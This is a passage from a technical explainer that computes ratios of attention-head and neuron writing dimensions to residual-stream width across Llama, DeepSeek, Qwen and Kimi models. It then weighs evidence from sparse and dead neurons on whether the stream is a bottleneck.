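The effect on the ratio depends on how the developer uses the saved weights. If they make the model smaller, $R$ doesn't change. If they add query heads to the existing groups, $R$ rises more than if they added neurons, because each new head dimension needs two sets of weights while a gated neuron needs three. In the same example, $a$ would go from 1 to 1.875 and $r$ from 3.67 to 4.54.

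Alibaba made this kind of exchange when it went from Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-32B. Both have 64 layers, a $d_{\text{model}}$ of 5,120 and eight key-value heads. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 query heads and 27,648 neurons per layer, according to *Reviser*, so its $a$ is 1 and its $m$ is 5.4. Qwen3-32B has 3,072 more head dimensions and 2,048 fewer neurons per layer. Each layer still has $18.6\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights, but $R$ rose from about 410 to 422.

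PaLM effectively uses the attention parameters saved by multi-query attention to make its heads wider. Pope and colleagues built a multi-head version of PaLM 540B, halving the head width to 128 to keep the number of attention parameters the same. This version has an $a$ of one third and an $R$ of 511, compared with 551 for the real model. Its cache is also much larger, so on 64 chips processing 128 texts at once, it could handle at most 1,320 tokens per text, while the multi-query model could handle 43,000.

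### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a d_model of 8,192, like Llama 1 65B. Its heads still write 8,192 dimensions per layer, but it has 28,672 neurons per layer instead of 22,016. This raises $m$ from 2.69 to 3.5 and $R$ from 295 to 360.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say they widened the MLP to compensate for smaller attention blocks. They compared multi-head, multi-query and grouped-query attention in models with 30 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. To keep the overall parameter counts similar, they multiplied the number of MLP neurons by 1.33 for multi-query attention and by 1.3 for grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads.

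These factors are a little larger than necessary. If the multi-head model followed the 8/3 rule, as Llama 1 did, a factor of 1.22 would exactly compensate for eight-way sharing, and no amount of sharing would require more than 1.25. The two modified models would then have had about 5% more weights in their layers than the multi-head model, but nearly the same number as each other.

The same factor probably determined the shape of the 70B model. Two thirds of four times 8,192 is about 21,845, and multiplying by 1.3 gives about 28,400. The next multiple of 4,096 is 28,672, the actual number of neurons.

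By the formula, compensating exactly for the smaller attention blocks would have raised $R$ by 47, from 295 to about 342. The remaining 18 points of the increase come from making the layers larger, which is also why the model has about 69 billion parameters instead of 65 billion.

In the 30B test, the grouped-query model performed about as well as the multi-head model on most tasks and better than the multi-query model on average. For example, it scored 75.4% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, compared with 75.1% for the multi-head model. Its per-layer ratio was about a fifth higher than the multi-head model's, but it also had fewer value dimensions and slightly more parameters. The test is therefore evidence that the three changes work in combination, but it doesn't show that a higher ratio alone is harmless.

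Touvron and colleagues used grouped-query attention only in the 34B and 70B Llama 2 models, where the key-value cache was becoming a bottleneck, and kept multi-head attention in the 7B and 13B models. Eight key-value heads also suited the hardware, because the team ran its largest models on eight GPUs and each could hold one head. With a single shared head, they would have had to copy it to all eight GPUs or divide the texts among them.

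### Llama 3

All three sizes of Llama 3 have eight key-value heads of width 128, while the number of query heads grows with the stream.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| d_model | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Query heads | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Neurons per layer | 14,336 | 28,672 | 53,248 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $m$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
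| **$R$** | **144** | **360** | **535.5** |
| Value dimensions per token in each layer | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Value dimensions in all layers, per stream dimension | 8 | 10 | 7.9 |

Llama 3 8B has the same depth and stream width as Llama 1 7B, but its wider MLP blocks raise $R$ from 118 to 144. From the 8B to the 405B model, the layers' parameter count grows about 58-fold and $R$ grows 3.7-fold, close to the 3.9-fold increase that the cube-root rule gives for a constant shape.

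The last row of the table gives the number of value dimensions one token has across the whole model, divided by d_model. If query heads did not share value heads, this figure would equal the number of layers, which is 126 for the 405B model. With sharing, it is slightly lower in the 405B model than in the 8B model, although $R$ is almost four times as high. For PaLM 540B, which has one key-value head of width 256 per layer, it is 1.6.

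A high $R$ in a model like this therefore mostly reflects how much a token's stream receives from its own neurons and from the many ways its heads can mix earlier values. It is a poor measure of how much each earlier token can pass on. Keys also carry information from earlier tokens, but only by affecting the attention weights, and sharing them across heads reduces their number as much as it reduces the number of values.

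### Multi-head latent attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a different method to shrink the cache, multi-head latent attention. As *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes it, the layer compresses the information for all keys and values of a token into one short vector, the latent, and stores only that. It then reconstructs separate keys and values for each head with small additional matrices. If $c_j$ is the latent of token $j$ and $W_{\text{up}}^{h}$ is the matrix that reconstructs the values for head $h$, the head adds

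$$W_O^{h}\, W_{\text{up}}^{h} \sum_j A_{j}^{h}\, c_j$$

Each head has its own values, so two heads that attend to the same token usually have different result vectors, unlike two heads in the same group in grouped-query attention. But a token's values for all heads are computed from the same latent. If every head attends to the same token, the layer can write in at most as many independent directions as the latent has dimensions. With a latent of 512 dimensions, for example, 16 heads of width 128 have 2,048 writing dimensions, but each token supplies at most 512 independent value dimensions. Adding heads raises $a$ but does not raise this limit.

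The keys in these models can also be wider than the values. *Positions Are Not Facts* lists a key width of 192 and a value width of 128 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A head's result vector is a mixture of values, so only the value width counts towards $a$.

The 36B model in *K2-Horizon* adds capacity on the value side instead. It uses mixture-of-value attention, which stores 64 value matrices in a layer and uses four of them for each token. The published parameter count fits 64 matrices of the usual size, each producing 1,024 value dimensions. If the layer adds the four outputs together, a token still has only 1,024 value dimensions, but the layer can compute them in many more ways. Either way, the 32 query heads write 4,096 dimensions into a stream of 2,560, so $a$ is 1.6, the same as in the 3.7B model with ordinary values.

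## How mixture-of-experts layers and narrow output projections change the count

Every model in the tables so far runs all of its neurons on every token. Many of the largest open models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the MLP block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. This lets a developer add neurons without adding much computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Its $R$ is about 300 counting only the neurons that run for a given token, and about 4,400 counting all of them.

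Some models from 2026 also compress the outputs of heads or experts before adding them to the stream. The ratio for these models depends on whether one counts dimensions before or after compression.

### How a layer chooses its experts

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layer with 256 routed experts, of which eight run for a given token, and one shared expert that always runs. For each token, the layer does the following:

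1. It takes the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector for each routed expert. A sigmoid function turns each result into an affinity between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest affinities, after a small adjustment that spreads tokens more evenly across experts.
3. It divides the eight affinities by their sum, which gives eight weights that add up to one.
4. It runs the eight experts, each a gated MLP block with 2,048 neurons, multiplies their outputs by the weights, and adds them to the stream. The shared expert adds its output without a weight.

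If $S$ is the shared expert, $E_i$ is a routed expert and $g_i$ is its weight, the stream changes as follows:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + S(x) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen}} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

The other 248 experts write nothing to this token's stream, although they may write to the next token's.

### Stored and active neurons

A mixture-of-experts layer has two MLP expansion ratios. The stored ratio counts the neurons of all its experts, and the active ratio counts only those that run for one token:

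$$m_{\text{stored}} = \frac{\text{all experts} \times \text{neurons per expert}}{d_{\text{model}}}, \qquad m_{\text{active}} = \frac{\text{experts that run} \times \text{neurons per expert}}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B as a running example. Each layer has 128 experts of 1,536 neurons each, and eight experts run for each token. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the stored ratio is 48 and the active ratio is 3. All attention heads run for every token, so $a$ is the same in both counts.

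The active ratio measures how many neurons can write to one token's stream, and so how much their outputs can interfere there. It is also the fairer comparison with a dense model, where every neuron runs. Elango and colleagues treat the number of active neurons as a measure of how much nonlinear computation a layer can do. They cite a classical result that the squared error of a network with one hidden layer can fall in inverse proportion to its number of neurons, whatever the width of its input.

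The stored ratio measures how many write directions training has to fit into the stream per stream dimension. Two neurons could share a direction without interfering in any token's stream if their experts never run on the same token. But the value along that direction wouldn't be enough for a later component to distinguish which neuron had been active.

Later layers also have to read the outputs of many different experts. An attention head applies the same value matrix to every token, whichever experts processed it. If DeepSeek-V3 assigned each token to eight routed experts at random, a 100-token text would use about 96% of a layer's routed experts. A head that reads from all 100 tokens would therefore read outputs from nearly all of that layer's stored neurons, even though only a small fraction of them wrote to any one token.

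In a 16-billion-parameter test model, DeepSeek found that the model used different experts for different kinds of text, especially when DeepSeek balanced the load across experts without an extra training penalty. For a text on a single subject, the number of neurons in regular use probably lies between the active and stored counts.

Counting every stored expert also assumes that training uses them all. Routers can learn to send tokens to only a few experts. To prevent this, DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's affinity when it selects experts. After each training step, the training code lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. The bias affects only the selection, so it doesn't change how strongly a chosen expert writes.

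### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a d_model of 7,168. Each layer has 128 heads with values of width 128, so the heads write 16,384 dimensions and $a$ is 2.29. The model's latent attention doesn't affect this count.

The first three layers have ordinary MLP blocks with 18,432 neurons, and the other 58 have 257 experts of 2,048 neurons. Nine experts run for each token, which also makes 18,432 active neurons. The active expansion ratio is therefore 2.57 in every layer:

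$$R_{\text{active}} = 61 \times (2.29 + 2.57) \approx 296$$

The 257 experts of a mixture-of-experts layer have 526,336 neurons in total, or 73.4 for each dimension of the stream:

$$R_{\text{stored}} = 61 \times 2.29 + 3 \times 2.57 + 58 \times 73.4 \approx 4{,}406$$

DeepSeek-V3's active ratio, which counts only the dimensions used for each token, is almost the same as Llama 1 65B's ratio of 295. Its stored ratio, which counts all experts, is more than twice the 1,920 of T5-11B's encoder. The two models are similar per layer. A mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 has about 76 stored writing dimensions for each stream dimension, and an encoder layer in T5-11B has 80. But T5-11B runs all of its neurons on every token, while DeepSeek-V3 runs only some of its experts.

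The published parameter counts confirm these dimensions. Each expert has about 44 million weights ($3 \times 7{,}168 \times 2{,}048$), and all the experts together have 656 billion, or 98% of the model. The attention blocks, the three ordinary MLP blocks and the vocabulary tables bring the total to 671 billion.

DeepSeek also trained the model with a module that predicts one token further ahead. Developers can discard this module when they run the model, so neither count includes it.

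### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its grouped output projection

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors to V3, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. V4-Pro has the same depth and d_model as V3. It carries a state four times as wide between layers, but each layer still reads and writes vectors of 7,168 numbers, so the ratio's denominator is 7,168.

All 61 layers of V4-Pro use experts. Each layer has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, with 3,072 neurons each. The shared expert and six routed ones run for each token, so the active expansion ratio is $7 \times 3{,}072 / 7{,}168 = 3$ and the stored ratio is $385 \times 3{,}072 / 7{,}168 = 165$.

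In the first three layers, a fixed rule assigns six routed experts to each vocabulary entry, so a given word or word piece always uses the same six. The stored ratio for these layers counts the experts available across the whole vocabulary, although any one token can use only its six routed experts.

The attention blocks are harder to count. Each has 128 heads with result vectors of width 512, four times as wide as in V3. Together they produce 65,536 numbers, or 9.14 for each dimension of the stream. One full output matrix for all of them would be expensive, so DeepSeek uses a grouped output projection:

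1. The layer divides its 128 heads into 16 groups of eight.
2. It stacks the eight result vectors of each group into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. It multiplies this vector by a matrix that belongs to the group, which reduces it to 1,024 numbers.
4. It stacks the 16 shortened vectors into one vector of 16,384 numbers, multiplies that by a final matrix, and adds the resulting 7,168 numbers to the stream.

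A single output matrix would have about 470 million weights in each layer. The grouped version has 67 million in step 3 and 117 million in step 4, about 61% fewer in total. Grouping removes about 17 billion weights across all 61 layers. Without it, V4-Pro would use about 66 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion.

There is no nonlinear function between steps 3 and 4, so each head still has its own output matrix in effect. It is the product of two smaller ones:

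$$W_O^{h} = U_{g}\, D_{h}$$

Here $D_h$ maps head $h$'s result to 1,024 numbers shared by its group $g$, and $U_g$ expands those to the width of the stream. Each head can still write in 512 independent directions, but the eight heads in a group share 1,024 directions. With separate output matrices, they could write in 4,096.

Within each group, at least 3,072 independent combinations of the heads' outputs cancel before reaching the stream. The layer can still write in every direction of the stream, because its 16 groups together supply 16,384 dimensions and the stream has only 7,168.

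There are thus two possible head ratios. Counting the heads' result vectors, as for the other models, gives an $a$ of 9.14. Counting the shortened vectors gives 2.29. The two active totals are

$$61 \times (9.14 + 3) \approx 741 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 61 \times (2.29 + 3) \approx 322$$

The lower total better measures how much enters the stream. A group of heads in V4-Pro counts as 1,024 writing dimensions because its output has to pass through a vector of that length, just as a head in GPT-2 small counts as 64 and not 768. The higher total is still useful for measuring how much the heads compute, and the difference between the two totals shows how much the heads' output is compressed before it reaches the stream.

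After compression, V4-Pro's attention block writes 16,384 dimensions, the same as V3's, so the increase in the lower count from 296 for V3 to 322 for V4-Pro comes entirely from the experts. The stored total is about 10,200 with compressed heads and 10,600 without, so it changes little with the way heads are counted.

The heads cannot always use even 16,384 dimensions, because they share values, as in grouped-query attention. Each cache entry is a single vector of 512 numbers that all 128 heads use as both key and value. For given attention weights, the heads must therefore attend to at least 32 entries to fill all 16,384 dimensions.

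### DeepSeek-V4-Flash

V4-Flash has 43 layers and a d_model of 4,096. In each layer, its 64 heads of width 512 produce 32,768 numbers, which the model compresses in eight groups to 8,192. The ratio of head outputs to d_model is therefore 8 before compression and 2 after it. This assumes that the first two layers, which attend only to the most recent tokens, have the same heads as the rest.

Each layer has 257 experts of 2,048 neurons, as in V3, and seven of them run for each token. The stored expansion ratio is 128.5, compared with 73.4 in V3, because the stream is narrower. The active ratio is 3.5. Active $R$ is 494.5 before compression and 236.5 after it, and stored $R$ is about 5,870 before and 5,610 after.

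DeepSeek compared the base version of V4-Flash with that of V3.2, a larger model that has V3's layer dimensions. V4-Flash did better on most tests, scoring 88.7 against 87.8 on MMLU, for example. It did worse on some, including a programming benchmark where it scored 56.8 against 63.9. Its stored ratio is about a third higher than V3.2's, so having more neurons per stream dimension didn't prevent the smaller model from matching the larger one. But DeepSeek also changed the attention design, the training data and the training method, and it credits the gains to all of these.

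### Kimi K3 and its latent experts

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, a d_model of 7,168 and 96 heads. The first layer has an ordinary MLP block, and each of the other 92 has two shared experts and 896 routed experts, of which 16 run for each token.

The model alternates between two kinds of attention. Both have values of width 128, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a data page based on the configuration file. The heads therefore write 12,288 dimensions in every layer, and $a$ is 1.71. According to the same file, the ordinary MLP block has 33,792 neurons, or 4.71 for each dimension of the stream.

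The routed experts don't read from the stream or write to it directly. They work in a smaller space of 3,584 dimensions, called the latent, which is half as wide as the stream. Elango and colleagues at Nvidia developed this design, and Moonshot AI adapted it as follows:

1. A matrix $W_{\downarrow}$ reduces the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.
2. Each of the 16 chosen experts reads this shorter vector. It has 3,072 neurons, and their write directions are also 3,584 numbers long.
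3. The layer adds up the experts' weighted outputs, still within the latent, and normalises the sum.
4. A second matrix, $W_{\uparrow}$, expands the sum to 7,168 numbers, and the layer adds it to the stream.

The shared experts skip these steps and work at the full width of the stream. With $S_j$ for a shared expert, $E_i$ for a routed expert and $p_i$ for its weight, the whole operation is

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \sum_{j} S_j(x) + W_{\uparrow}\,\text{Norm}\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen}} p_i\, E_i(W_{\downarrow}\, x)\Big)$$

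All routed experts in a layer use the same $W_{\uparrow}$, which has 3,584 columns. Their contribution to the stream is a combination of these columns, so it stays within the same subspace of at most 3,584 dimensions. This is true whichever 16 experts run, and would be true if all 896 ran at once. Adding more experts would raise the neuron count but wouldn't let the layer write in any new directions.

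The layer has 2,752,512 routed neurons, or 768 for each dimension of the latent. Only 49,152 of them run for one token, but that is still almost 14 for each dimension. Their outputs therefore overlap heavily before they reach the stream, and the expansion in step 4 can't separate them.

In any one layer, the routed experts can write to at most half of the stream's dimensions, and only the heads and the shared experts can write to the rest. But each layer has its own $W_{\uparrow}$, so the routed experts of different layers can write to different parts of the stream.

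*Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, places step 3, which normalises the sum, just before the expansion. Normalisation sets the vector's length, so the chosen experts together determine only its direction. Each neuron's contribution then depends on what the other active neurons write, so the routed part of the layer is no longer a simple sum of separate contributions, though the number of directions stays the same.

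The configuration file gives one width for all experts, 3,072 neurons. If the shared experts also have this width, the whole model has about 2.78 trillion parameters. About 104 billion of these are active, not counting the input embedding table, where the model only looks up one row per token. Both figures match those arxiviq reports, which confirms that the width applies to the shared experts too.

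The next table gives the number of writing dimensions per stream dimension for one mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K3. The last column counts the routed experts' output at the latent, through which it all passes.

| | Active neurons | Stored neurons | Counted at the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Shared experts | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Routed experts | 6.86 | 384 | 0.5 |
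| **Per-layer ratio ($r$)** | **9.43** | **386.6** | **3.07** |

Over all 93 layers, including the first, $R$ is about 874 if we count active neurons and 35,571 if we count stored neurons. If we count at the latent instead, $R$ is 289 in both cases, because the latent has 3,584 dimensions no matter how many experts feed into it.

*Kimi K3 for All*, a version of K3 with 1.27 billion parameters, keeps the original's design and half-width latent but has only 40 routed experts per layer. Its stored expansion ratio is about 18, compared with 385 in the original. But the ratio for each mixture-of-experts layer, when counted at the latent, is 3.1 dimensions written for each dimension of the stream, almost the same as in the full model.

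Kimi K3 also doesn't use a plain running sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that Kimi K3's layers form eight blocks and that each layer can weight the outputs of earlier blocks separately. All three totals therefore indicate less directly how crowded the model's stream is than they would in an ordinary transformer.

### What narrow experts cost

Developers use latent experts mainly for speed. When a model serves few users at once, most of the time goes to loading expert weights from memory. When it serves many, most goes to sending vectors between chips. Narrower experts reduce both. Elango and colleagues use the savings to add more experts. If the latent is a quarter as wide as the stream, a layer can have four times as many experts for the same number of weights.

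The paper compares three versions of a model with about 95 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the latent has 1,024, and each expert has 2,688 neurons. The table leaves out two shared experts, which are the same in every version.

| | Standard | Latent, same number running | Latent, four times as many running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts that run | 6 of 128 | 6 of 512 | 24 of 512 |
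| Active parameters | 8.47B | 5.62B | 8.44B |
| Active routed neurons per stream dimension | 3.94 | 3.94 | 15.75 |
| Routed dimensions that reach the stream, per stream dimension | 3.94 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 58.95 | 61.06 | 62.23 |
| Mathematics | 64.39 | 63.61 | 64.88 |

The second version has as many active neurons as the standard model, but its routed experts can write to only a quarter of the stream's dimensions in each layer. It did better than the standard model on MMLU and slightly worse on mathematics, with about the same validation loss. The third version did better than the standard model on every group of tasks.

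The latent models also had four times as many stored neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that narrow writing is harmless. In a smaller model with 16 billion parameters, the team cut the width to a quarter without adding experts, and the loss became clearly worse. But this also removed most of the experts' weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the narrower path to the stream.

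More experts also allow many more combinations. A layer can choose 6 of 128 experts in 5.4 billion ways and 24 of 512 in about $10^{41}$ ways. Elango and colleagues think this variety improves the model, but neither the active nor the stored ratio measures it.

They also varied the width of the latent in the 16-billion-parameter model, and quality held up as long as the latent was at least a quarter as wide as the stream. They suggest this limit exists because each task needs a minimum number of dimensions. Kimi K3's latent is half as wide as its stream, well within the range that worked in their test, although K3 is far larger and has a different balance of experts.

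### The four models compared

The last two columns of this table count DeepSeek-V4's heads after the grouped projection and Kimi K3's routed experts at the latent dimension. DeepSeek-V3 uses neither compression, so its figures don't change.

| Model | Active $R$ | Stored $R$ | Active $R$ after compression | Stored $R$ after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 296 | 4,406 | 296 | 4,406 |
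| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 494.5 | 5,870 | 236.5 | 5,612 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 741 | 10,623 | 322 | 10,204 |
| Kimi K3 | 874 | 35,571 | 289 | 289 |

Kimi K3 has the highest ratio of the four by both of the first two counts. After compression, its active ratio is slightly below that of DeepSeek-V3, which has about a quarter as many parameters and 32 fewer layers. By this measure, all four models have ratios between 236 and 322, in the same range as dense models such as Llama 1 65B and below Llama 3 70B, at 360.

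The stored ratios differ much more, and they depend heavily on how the experts connect to the residual stream. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes to the stream through its own output matrix, so the model's stored ratio of 10,204 counts more than a million separate write directions per layer. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many neurons in each mixture-of-experts layer, but nearly all of them write through one shared path of 3,584 dimensions.

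Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026, keeps much of K3's structure. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it still has 93 layers, but 24 of them now use attention that selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token instead of reading them all. Like the sparse attention in GPT-3, this doesn't change how much the heads write. All of K3's ratios still apply if the heads and experts also kept their sizes.

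The two mixture-of-experts models in *K2-Horizon*, also from November 2026, follow DeepSeek's design of many small routed experts alongside shared ones. Like DeepSeek-V3, they have ordinary MLP blocks in their first three layers, so multiplying the ratio of one expert layer by the total number of layers would overstate their stored $R$. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models use latent experts, so their routed neurons need the same separate count as Kimi K3's.

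## Whether a high ratio shows that the stream is a bottleneck

Elhage and colleagues inferred from the number of writing dimensions that space in the stream must be scarce, though they offered this as an expectation and not as a proof. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Heads and neurons write far more dimensions than the stream has.
2. Each of these dimensions carries information of its own.
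3. Later layers must still be able to read what earlier layers wrote.
4. Messages therefore have to share dimensions, in superposition.

In the published configurations, $R$ is 60 for GPT-2 small and in the hundreds for most larger models. But these configurations don't specify how much information the outputs carry or how long it has to last. Measurements on trained models suggest that many outputs add little on a given token and that some of what layers write fades or disappears later. A high ratio still makes it likely that outputs share some dimensions, but it probably overstates how many separate pieces of information the stream holds at once.

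### What a layer can compute from one input

All 3,072 neurons in an MLP block of GPT-2 small take the same 768 numbers as input, and those numbers determine every activation. If the neurons were linear, the block could produce at most 768 independent signals, and the other 2,304 activations would be linear combinations of them.

Because neurons are nonlinear, a block can produce more separately useful signals than it has inputs. Suppose two directions of the stream hold the values $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ gives 1 only if both are 1. The two inputs determine this result, but no weighted sum of them equals it, even with a constant added. An attention head's value vector is a linear function of the normalised stream, so a head that has to copy this result to another token can't compute it from $x$ and $y$. The neuron has to write it to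 the stream as a separate signal. With 768 such inputs there are 294,528 pairs, and the result for any pair could be useful.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes theoretical networks of width $d$ that emulate circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 768, $d^{1.5}$ is about 21,000. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Adler and Shavit found that on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons can compute $m'$ pairwise operations like the one above. *Compressed Computation* also notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights, with nearly all connections at zero, to limit the interference at each neuron.

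Each neuron could therefore still carry its own information, even though the neurons share an input. But the constructions show only what a network could do, and a neuron in a trained model may add nothing for most tokens.

### Silent neurons

A ReLU neuron writes nothing when its activation is zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured the share of neurons active on a given token in T5-Base, which uses ReLU. About half were active at the start of training. By the end, the average across all encoder and decoder layers was 2.7%, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

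This is enough to work out an adjusted ratio. Each encoder layer has 3,072 neurons and a stream of 768 dimensions, and its heads together match the stream. At 2.7%, about 83 neurons per layer write to a given token's stream:

$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = 12 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.027 \times 3{,}072}{768}\right) \approx 13.3$$

| T5-Base encoder | All neurons | Active neurons only |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons writing in each layer | 3,072 | 83 |
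| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $m$ | 4 | 0.11 |
| **$R$** | **60** | **13.3** |

Neurons contribute 48 to the original ratio of 60, but only 1.3 to the adjusted ratio of 13.3, which counts about 1,000 active neurons across all 12 layers writing to a stream of 768 dimensions. Even if every layer were as active as the densest one, the adjusted ratio would be only 17.8. Attention heads account for about 90% of the adjusted ratio of 13.3 because the adjustment treats them as fully active.

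Like the active ratio of a mixture-of-experts model, the adjusted ratio counts only what writes to one token's stream and leaves out the write directions that other tokens use. Li and colleagues tracked each neuron in the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base over about 410,000 tokens. About 93.5% of the neurons were active less than a tenth of the time, but every neuron was active at some point. So all 3,072 write directions in that layer are used, though seldom together. In the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, superposition worked well under this condition.

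Li and colleagues' other experiments make it less likely that training silences neurons because the stream is crowded. Image models that they trained on random labels also ended up with fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer active, and they tentatively attribute the sparsity to how training unfolds. When they widened the MLP blocks of a T5 model, the number of active neurons rose but their share fell, so the adjusted ratio grew more slowly than $R$.

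### Dead neurons

Some neurons in other models never seem to activate. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) tested Meta's OPT models, which also use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, law, medicine and other material. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. If such a layer has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, fewer than 1.2 of the four, on average, wrote anything during the test. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test data.

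Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited set of simple patterns, such as particular words, and have more neurons than they need. Later layers handle meanings, which are far more numerous, so they use all their neurons. If this is right, the ratio overstates the load mainly in the early layers of large models.

Most current models use gated neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures sparsity in these models by keeping only the largest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. It then finds the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy on nine tasks. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, this share tended to rise with model size, though it varied a good deal between tasks. Larger models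 therefore have higher ratios, but they also tend to be able to do without a larger share of their neurons on a given token.

Dead neurons occur in gated models too, and the training algorithm can cause them. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an algorithm that many developers now use to update the weights during training. When an MLP block has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, Muon can give some neurons much smaller updates than others. A neuron with small updates learns slowly, which keeps its later updates small, until it hardly contributes to the output. Dewulf and colleagues found dead neurons, mostly in early layers, in every open-weight Muon-trained model they inspected. They found none in the small experts of mixture-of-experts models. This fits their explanation, because the problem arises only when a block has more neurons than its input has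 dimensions.

Aurora, an alternative to the Muon training algorithm, gives all neurons updates of similar size. It prevented neuron death in experiments, and a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained with Aurora scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU than one trained with Muon. The advantage grew with the width of the MLP blocks. Switching to Aurora leaves $R$ unchanged but increases the number of neurons that write to the stream. If the stream had no room for more information, we would expect the extra neurons to hurt performance, or at least not improve it. However, the comparison isn't a clean test, because Aurora also changes how the surviving neurons learn.

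Some developers accept inactive neurons in exchange for speed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on neuron activity. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of the neurons stayed at zero throughout a training step of about a million tokens.

Even active neurons may largely repeat one another, as the slow growth of strong directions in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* suggested. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, found that this growth also depends on the training algorithm. They trained versions of a 160-million-parameter model with one to eight neurons per stream dimension. The number of strong directions grew as the number of neurons to the power of 0.29 with AdamW, the usual algorithm, and 0.82 with Muon. For the same increase in the ratio, doubling the neurons would therefore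 add 22% more strong directions with AdamW and 77% more with Muon.

These results show that Muon can leave some neurons dead while making the rest more varied. Two models with the same configuration file can therefore differ greatly in how many separate signals their neurons produce.

### How much of the stream the outputs fill

Another way to test whether writing dimensions carry separate information is to look at what reaches the stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors each of attention output, MLP output and the stream itself, mainly from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how many dimensions each set of vectors occupies with the effective rank:

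$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the total spread (the sum of the singular values) that lies along the $k$-th independent direction. With two directions, the effective rank is 2 if their shares are equal and 1.38 if the shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

They also reduced each output to its strongest directions and counted how many the model needed to recover 99% of the loss caused by removing the output entirely.

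| Share of the 4,096 dimensions | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Directions with at least 1% of the largest spread | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The heads in this layer write 4,096 dimensions, so $a$ is 1, but about 1,600 directions account for nearly all of what they write. GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models gave similar effective ranks. Wang and colleagues trace much of the narrowing to the output matrix, where different heads write to overlapping subspaces.

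The 32 heads of this layer could write to the stream without overlapping, because 32 heads of 128 dimensions each add up to exactly the stream's 4,096. They overlap anyway, so a shortage of dimensions within the layer can't be the reason. They may overlap because they do related work, or because they avoid directions that other layers use.

The stream's effective rank is consistent with high demand for space, since nearly every dimension matters to the prediction. But effective rank can't exceed the number of dimensions. A stream with as many features as dimensions and a stream with ten times more features than dimensions could both have an effective rank equal to 90% of their dimensions, so this method can't detect superposition.

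### Components that remove what others wrote

If later layers no longer need a message, a component can cancel it and free its space. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Some neurons had write directions nearly opposite to their read directions, so they subtract what they detect. Some heads attended mainly to the current token, and the matrix mapping what they read to what they write had large negative eigenvalues, so they write vectors along certain directions back with the sign reversed. They warned that these components might delete information only in particular circumstances, rather than routinely clearing space.

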